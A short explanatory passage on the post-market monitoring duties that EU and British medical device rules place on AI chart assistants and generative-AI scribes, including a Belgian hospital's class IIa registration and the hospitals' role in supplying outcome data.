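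The European Union's medical device regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after launch, with stricter reporting for higher-risk classes. The regulation can cover chart assistants as well as diagnostic software. Saint-Luc registered its assistant with the Belgian regulator as a device made for use within the hospital, and Griot and colleagues put it in class IIa, a medium-risk category. A hospital that takes this route must review its experience with the device and correct problems. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, but these are being phased in.

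In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require device manufacturers to collect and assess safety data after launch and report serious incidents. NHS England's 2025 guidance treats scribes that use generative AI to summarise consultations as likely medical devices, so a scribe may fall under these rules in England but not under the FDA's. British and American regulators were still working on frameworks for generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

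Most of these duties fall on the manufacturer. A manufacturer may see its tool's drafts, but it usually can't see what later happened to the patient or how long clinicians spent checking, so hospitals have to supply much of the data for the nine outcomes.
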